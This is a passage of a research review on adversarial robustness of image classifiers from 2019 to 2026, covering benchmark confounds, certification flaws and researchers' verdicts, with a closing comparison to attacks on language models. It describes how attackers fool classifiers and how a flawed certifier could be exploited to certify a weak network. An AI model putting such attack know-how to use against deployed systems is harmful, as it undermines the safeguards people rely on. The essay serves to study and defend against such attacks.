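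Croce and colleagues also designed RobustBench to need only a reasonable amount of computing. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, needed 180 evaluations per model, and they described the computing required as a serious obstacle to testing large networks or extending their benchmark to ImageNet.

Mangal and colleagues expect tools built for Lp robustness to be useful elsewhere. For instance, a researcher can describe a rotation by its angle and limit that angle just as the benchmark limits a pixel value. The results of Kang and colleagues partly support this, since Lp training improved robustness to quite different attacks.

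Some researchers argue for certification mainly on the grounds that it ends the cycle of broken defences. They prove that a network's accuracy under any permitted attack is at least its certified accuracy, given two assumptions. Images of different classes must be at least twice the perturbation budget apart, and no change within the budget may alter an image's true label. They say that the first assumption is well supported by data and makes the second feasible.

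Even when the classes in a dataset are well separated, a change within the perturbation budget can alter the label people give an image. In MNIST, the closest training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice a budget of 0.3. Yet at that budget, Tramèr and colleagues changed the label that people gave to 21% of the digits. We can learn little about altered images from the distances between images in the dataset, because the dataset doesn't contain the altered ones.

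A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issues it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three flaws in a published certifier, two of them programming errors and one a result of rounding in computer arithmetic. One of the programming errors affects networks with very small weights. An attacker could publish such a network, and the certifier would approve it as far more robust than it was. A certified network could therefore be vulnerable even to attacks within the Lp limit it was certified for. The paper also presents a new certifier, formally verified to be free of all three flaws.

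### Gains smaller than the effect of a setting

Even researchers who accept the Lp target need to know whether a new method has brought them closer to it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that this was often impossible to tell. They compared 21 published methods and found that their settings varied a great deal, even in details that authors rarely discussed.

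The most important difference was in weight decay, which shrinks every weight in the network slightly at each update. The 21 methods used three different values. Pang and colleagues trained the same network with each value, using plain adversarial training and changing nothing else.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
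| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

The choice changed robust accuracy by 5.76 points but barely changed clean accuracy, so nobody watching only the clean score would have noticed. At the time, the four leading methods that used no extra training images were only 0.9 points apart. Replacing the usual optimiser with Adam lowered robust accuracy by 5.67 points, while slightly softening the training labels raised it by up to 0.8 points.

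Weight decay also explains part of the nine-point rise between the 2017 network and the early-stopped network of 2020. The first was trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 and the second with 0.0005, a change that adds about 3.5 points in the table.

Random variation between training runs is much smaller. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the images. Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with five seeds at a budget of 0.031 and got an average of 54.28%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. At the slightly larger budget of 8/255, the standard deviation was 0.10 points.

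On the 2020 AutoAttack leaderboard, the original TRADES network scored 53.08% at a budget of 0.031. Self-adaptive training, a newer method, scored 53.34% with the same architecture and budget, a gain of 0.26 points, or 26 test images. If single runs of both methods vary with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times0.24\approx0.34$ points. Two equally good methods would then differ by at least 0.26 points over 40% of the time.

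The settings are a bigger problem than chance. TRADES had used a weight decay of 0.0002 and the newer method 0.0005. When Pang and colleagues gave TRADES the larger value, its average was 1.20 points above the original network's score, more than four times the claimed gain, and it overtook the newer method. (Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and nobody reported one for self-adaptive training.)

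Inconsistent training settings can hide a method's gains as well as exaggerate them. On the 2020 leaderboard, TRADES looked no better than plain adversarial training with early stopping. When Pang and colleagues used the same network, budget and weight decay for both, TRADES reached 53.83% robust accuracy and plain adversarial training reached 52.19%, a gain of about 1.6 points from the TRADES loss.

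This criticism applies mainly to new losses and training schedules. The gains of seven to nine points from extra photographs and synthetic images are too large for weight decay to explain, especially as the best comparisons kept most settings fixed. Such settings may still explain smaller gains. When another group later rebuilt the leading recipe, their version fell 3.7 points short of the original, which suggests that hidden settings still mattered after 2020.

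### Whether a better target would have avoided the stall

A benchmark that let the attacker choose among several kinds of change would have been more realistic and harder. If the 8/255 change were one of the options, accuracy against the worst option couldn't be higher than accuracy against that change alone, so the record would have been at most 74%. The results of Dai and colleagues suggest it would have been far lower.

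Averaging a model's scores over many attacks is more lenient than taking its worst-case score, but not all the methods that raised the Lp record improve the average. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, training with a million synthetic images raised a small network's average score to 69.14, above every model on their leaderboard, but left its worst-case score about the same. Larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones on both measures. Longer training improved the average but lowered the worst-case score, mostly because of attacks that warp the image.

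A broader benchmark might still have drawn attention to different methods. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations and uses no adversarial examples. It raised the average score against their six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Its L-infinity score rose only from 2.7 to 6.1, so the gain would barely have shown in RobustBench's main ranking. But L2 adversarial training did much better than AugMix on the six attacks, scoring 50.7.

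Progress would not have appeared to stall under a smaller perturbation budget, since adversarially trained networks already reach 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Researchers could have declared that version of the problem nearly solved, but the smaller budget would have made no difference to an attacker who could cover a stop sign with a bag.

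## What researchers concluded about the decade, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, researchers have mostly judged the work on Lp-norm robustness harshly. Someone who calls it a failure may mean that classifiers never became robust, that the field achieved too little for its effort, or that researchers passed up a better strategy. Nobody disputes the first claim, so the arguments are about the other two.

Many of the harsh verdicts come from Carlini, alone or with co-authors. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he agreed that his papers had probably broken more image-classifier defences than everyone else's combined. He knows the failures better than anyone, but spending so much time on bad defences may also have skewed his view of the field.

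### Comparisons with other fields, 2019

In his 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared progress in robustness research with progress in image generation. He compared the original generative adversarial network from 2014, an early kind of image generator, with an improved version from 2017. He then compared the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues with a 2019 paper on adversarial examples, and called the progress over those six years "less impressive" than three years of progress in image generation.

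The comparison with image generators puts robustness research at a disadvantage, because people judge a generator by its typical or even best pictures, whereas a robust classifier has to withstand the worst change an attacker can find. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can move up to eight steps in either direction, the picture has about $17^{3{,}072}\approx10^{3{,}780}$ permitted versions. The classifier fails on that picture if an attacker finds a single version that fools it.

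Carlini also listed defences from six conferences between 2016 and 2018 and marked every entry as broken, two of them only in part. But he proposed measuring progress by what researchers learn, and they had learned about gradient masking from the 2016 entry. From the 2017 entries they had learned how to choose an attack's loss and how errors carry over between networks. For 2019 he wrote only question marks, and said the field had learned less than he had hoped.

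These were mostly lessons about testing. Researchers used them a year later in AutoAttack, but learned much less from them about how to build a better classifier.

In another talk that year, Carlini (2019) borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist David Evans:

| Field | Success rate of attacks on a sound system | Success rate at which the field calls it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
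| Computer systems | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

Researchers considered a machine-learning defence sound even if it failed half the time, and broken only if it always failed. The record-holding model of 2024 fails on about 26% of attacked images.

In 2019, Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s. He concluded that researchers had made a lot of progress towards understanding robustness but still had much to learn. He made the same comparison and drew the same conclusion two years later (Carlini, 2021).

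### The view from the leaderboard, 2021

Croce and colleagues gave a more favourable account in 2021, after analysing the models on RobustBench. They agreed that many published scores were far too high and that every highly robust model still lost clean accuracy. But the more robust CIFAR-10 models also tended to be better at classifying similar photographs from other sources and pictures with common kinds of damage, and their robust accuracy tended to vary less from class to class.

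Making models robust had some bad side effects. A model's confidence should match its accuracy, so it should be right on 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence. The average mismatch was 21 percentage points for the robust models and 4 for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust models were underconfident. Rescaling their scores removed much of the mismatch. Models trained against L-infinity attacks were also worse at detecting when a picture belonged to none of the ten classes.

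The benefits may come partly from the extra images that many of the top models trained on, since more data also improves ordinary accuracy. The benefits are still a reason to value the work, even if no real attacker keeps to the 8/255 limit. Croce and colleagues pointed to uses outside security, such as explaining what a network responds to and stabilising the training of image generators. They also warned that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

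The leaderboard's later results also support a fairly favorable verdict. Between 2017 and 2024, the best model's error rate on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 56% to 26%. Halving the error rate is a considerable achievement because an attacker with full knowledge of the model can alter every image within the perturbation budget, whereas most machine learning tests use fixed inputs.

### A crisis in 2022 and "modest progress" in 2023

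In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022), Carlini again compared robustness research with image generation. He used a sad face to sum up nine years of work on robustness, whereas by then a program could draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square.

He again compared the field with cryptography. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used across the internet, had become "basically perfect" in under six years, he said, whereas undergraduates were still breaking newly published defences after more than six years of robustness research.

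Carlini himself later gave the best reply, in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He explained that cryptographers had spent 20 years or more attacking and repairing ciphers before they arrived at AES. The six-year comparison therefore starts too late. He added that a cipher only has to be hard to break, while a classifier also has to be useful.

Forecasters in a 2021 prediction contest also expected faster progress. They thought the CIFAR-10 record would reach 70.4% by the middle of 2022, but it stayed at 66.6%. AI did better than they expected on the contest's three other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and video recognition. The CIFAR-10 record passed 70.4% the following year, so their forecast was only slightly too optimistic.

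Carlini asked on one of his slides whether the field had made zero progress, and he answered "obviously not". He said evaluators had become very good at testing defences when they tried hard. Certified robustness on ImageNet was the result that surprised him most.

Certified accuracy had indeed risen quickly. In 2019, randomized smoothing reached 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, reached 77.8%, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. (The essay gives the radius as 0.5/255, but these certificates normally use the 0-to-1 scale.) This gain of almost 29 points in three years is far more than adversarial training achieved on CIFAR-10 in the same period. However, the radius is only about a twelfth of what the usual L-infinity budget for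 ImageNet would require.

FAR.AI concluded in its essay that robustness had received a great deal of attention "but with only modest progress". It acknowledged that defences had made attacks harder, since attackers now need better methods or larger changes. It contrasted this with ordinary software, where security has improved so much that few people can find a way to take over a major operating system remotely.

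Comparing classifiers to software understates how hard classifiers are to defend. An attacker can use gradients to search for inputs that fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, but cannot compute gradients through a compiled program to find its bugs.

FAR.AI also wrote that it knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Whether adversarial training is an exception depends on what "withstood" means. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 is easy to fool, but they described its weakness almost exactly.

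### "We plateaued", 2024

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given to a meeting of AI safety researchers on 21 July 2024, Carlini said, "We plateaued." He said researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem". FAR.AI describes the meeting in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024).

His evidence was the graph, where a straight line fitted to past records implied that the record should have reached about 90% by then. He had drawn it on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Equal steps on this scale become smaller in percentage points as accuracy nears 100%, so the line never predicts an accuracy above 100%.

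The record rose from 44.04% in 2017 (−0.24 on this scale) to 59.53% in 2019 (0.39). At that pace, it would have reached about 88% (1.95) by 2024, but it reached 73.71% (1.03). Progress from 2019 to 2024 was therefore about two fifths as fast as from 2017 to 2019.

Progress slowed markedly, though "plateaued" better describes the two years after the talk, when the leaderboard record did not change. The early pace was a poor guide to the future because much of the rise by 2019 came from extra photographs and better training settings, and researchers could not repeat those improvements.

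The slowdown looks worse given the number of papers published. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2019) counted over 1,000 papers, with more than one new paper a day. In 2021, Croce and colleagues gave a figure of more than 3,000.

| Year | Papers on adversarial examples | Record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 1,000 | 59.53% |
| 2021 | over 3,000 | 66.56% |
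| 2024 | over 9,000 | 73.71% |

The number of papers is a poor measure of the effort that went into the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The record rose by seven points while researchers wrote some 2,000 papers, and by another seven while they wrote some 6,000, but these counts include papers on new attacks, theory and other kinds of data. By April 2026, RobustBench listed only 98 CIFAR-10 models at the standard L-infinity budget, compared with about 9,000 papers in total. Even allowing for defences that never reached the leaderboard, most of the papers were not attempts to raise the record.

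Carlini gave a more charitable explanation for the plateau, which is that the problem may have been too hard because attackers have complete access to the model and can change any pixel. Yet in the same talk he said that any five-year-old can solve it, since a child can tell a cat from guacamole.

Those two remarks are difficult to reconcile. A child can label pictures that someone has altered to fool a network, but nobody can attack the child with the full access that attackers have to a network. The child has therefore solved an easier problem than the one researchers set for classifiers, and this success doesn't rule out that the researchers' problem was too hard.

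He advised AI safety researchers to choose their problems carefully, warning that "you're going to lose" if a problem includes adversarial examples as a special case.

### Fort's case for a different method, 2024

A month later, Fort drew nearly the opposite lesson in *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* (2024). He thought that researchers could make headway on the problem fairly quickly, and that AI safety researchers should work on it because it resembles theirs and is probably much easier. (He quoted Carlini as saying that the field "got nowhere", which is harsher than the "very limited progress" in the transcript.)

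Fort blamed the stall on adversarial training itself. He argued that it finds and removes a network's mistakes one by one, and that there are far too many possible images for this to work, especially with larger images and more classes. He took human vision as evidence that a better method exists.

This description understates what adversarial training achieves. The record model resists attacks on about 74% of test images it never saw in training, which it could not do if it had only memorised corrections. AdvXL also did well on ImageNet, which has much larger pictures and a hundred times as many classes, although the attacks had half the perturbation budget.

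Fort's own alternative, a multi-resolution ensemble, lost most of its accuracy once other researchers designed attacks for it. He had also argued from human vision, writing in 2024 that small changes able to fool people do not exist in general, even for an attacker with full access to the brain. In 2025 he reported changes within 8/255 that led people to mistake a house for a road. A few such pictures don't refute a claim about images in general, but they make it harder to treat human vision as proof that a solution already exists.

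### What 70% means to an attacker, 2025

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that adversarial training usually gives 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% accuracy under attack. He was impressed because this is "much bigger than 0", but unimpressed because even at 70%, one of an attacker's four tries will probably work.

The arithmetic supports his conclusion. If an attacker can try four different images and each attack has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. Against the 2024 record model, that chance is about 70%. Keeping it under 10% would require robust accuracy above 97%, but Bartoldson and colleagues forecast a ceiling of 90% even with unlimited computing.

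The error rate has halved, but the defence is nearly useless against an attacker who can keep trying.

### Two position papers, 2025 and 2026

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that progress stalled mostly because researchers concentrated on raising benchmark scores and paid too little attention to rigorous testing. More than 50 defences from leading conferences had failed in later evaluations, often against standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. They feared that researchers working on large language models (LLMs) would repeat the pattern.

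This explains the wasted papers well, but not the slow progress after AutoAttack. Schwinn and colleagues' comparison of image and LLM research doesn't explain it either. They credit image research with clear goals, generally reliable attacks, standard datasets and a shared leaderboard, and recommend much the same to LLM researchers. But image researchers had all of these by 2021, and their progress was still slow.

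Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged that focusing on a narrow, measurable problem can draw attention away from real threats and create a false sense of security. For example, image classifiers that do well against Lp attacks may fail when someone changes the colours or puts a patch on an object. Schwinn and colleagues still wanted more work on narrow problems, because researchers can at least tell whether they are making progress.

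Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, agreed with much of this in *Position* (2026), which first appeared in 2025. They called even "toy" problems such as Lp robustness "largely unsolved" and wrote that the field had struggled to fully understand why the vulnerability exists.

They mainly argued that attacks on LLMs are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers. A program can check whether an attack on an image has worked, but there is no such test for whether an LLM's answer is "harmful". People were also still finding better attacks on LLMs by hand than programs could.

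Rando and colleagues considered the opposite view, that LLM researchers have abandoned toy problems because they are finally working on real security problems. On this view, Lp perturbations were only a stand-in for these problems, worth studying because they were hard enough to drive progress.

They answered that someone trying to expose a serious danger can reasonably study a vague problem, but scientific understanding requires a precise one, even if it is artificial. They admitted that precise problems can also remain unsolved after a decade of work, as Lp robustness has, but argued that researchers who cannot make progress on precise problems have little hope with vaguer ones.

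Rando and colleagues argued that stopping typical attacks is different from withstanding the worst one, and that the field had barely improved at withstanding the worst. They were replying to people who said LLM security was already improving because newer models are harder to attack. Robust image classifiers did improve against the strongest attacks anyone could find, so their record is better than the one Rando and colleagues describe for LLMs.

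### Failure or a hard problem

Carlini, Schwinn and colleagues, and FAR.AI concluded that all the work on robustness had achieved little or only modest progress, while Croce and colleagues showed that the models had improved. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the same leaderboard can show real improvement that is still small for the effort spent.

Researchers disagree about strategy, mainly about whether Lp robustness was a good problem to choose. Rando and colleagues defend studying such problems for scientific purposes. In 2022 Carlini wanted more work on attacks and defences for practical systems, and in 2024 he suspected that the Lp problem was too hard. Fort would keep the problem but replace adversarial training, while Schwinn and colleagues would keep it and test more strictly.

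Researchers failed, rather than met a hard problem, only where they could have done better with the knowledge and tools of the time. Poor testing was such a failure, because the techniques that broke the defences of 2020 were already public. Better testing would have spared the field many useless papers.

If the inventors of those defences had worked on adversarial training instead, the record probably would not have risen much faster. Many other researchers did work on it, and most of their gains after 2020 came from more and better images. The diffusion models that generated these images did not exist in 2018, and few groups could have paid for the training run that set the 2024 record.

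After 2019, research groups trained oversized networks on too few images. They could have avoided this mistake, because theory and experiments had both indicated a shortage of data by then. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected it and needed only about a fifth less computing, so the mistake accounts for only a small part of the stall.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone will ever solve the problem. FAR.AI's 2023 essay put the chance that nobody will at 35%. Its definition of a solution covers all AI systems and requires only that attackers cannot exploit them to cause a catastrophe, so the figure is weak evidence about Lp accuracy. Fort expects a better design to solve the problem. In 2025 Carlini thought full robustness might be "basically impossible", though he had some hope of a new idea. His median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were. Engineers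 would then have to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, much as software companies have a second person review every change to their code.
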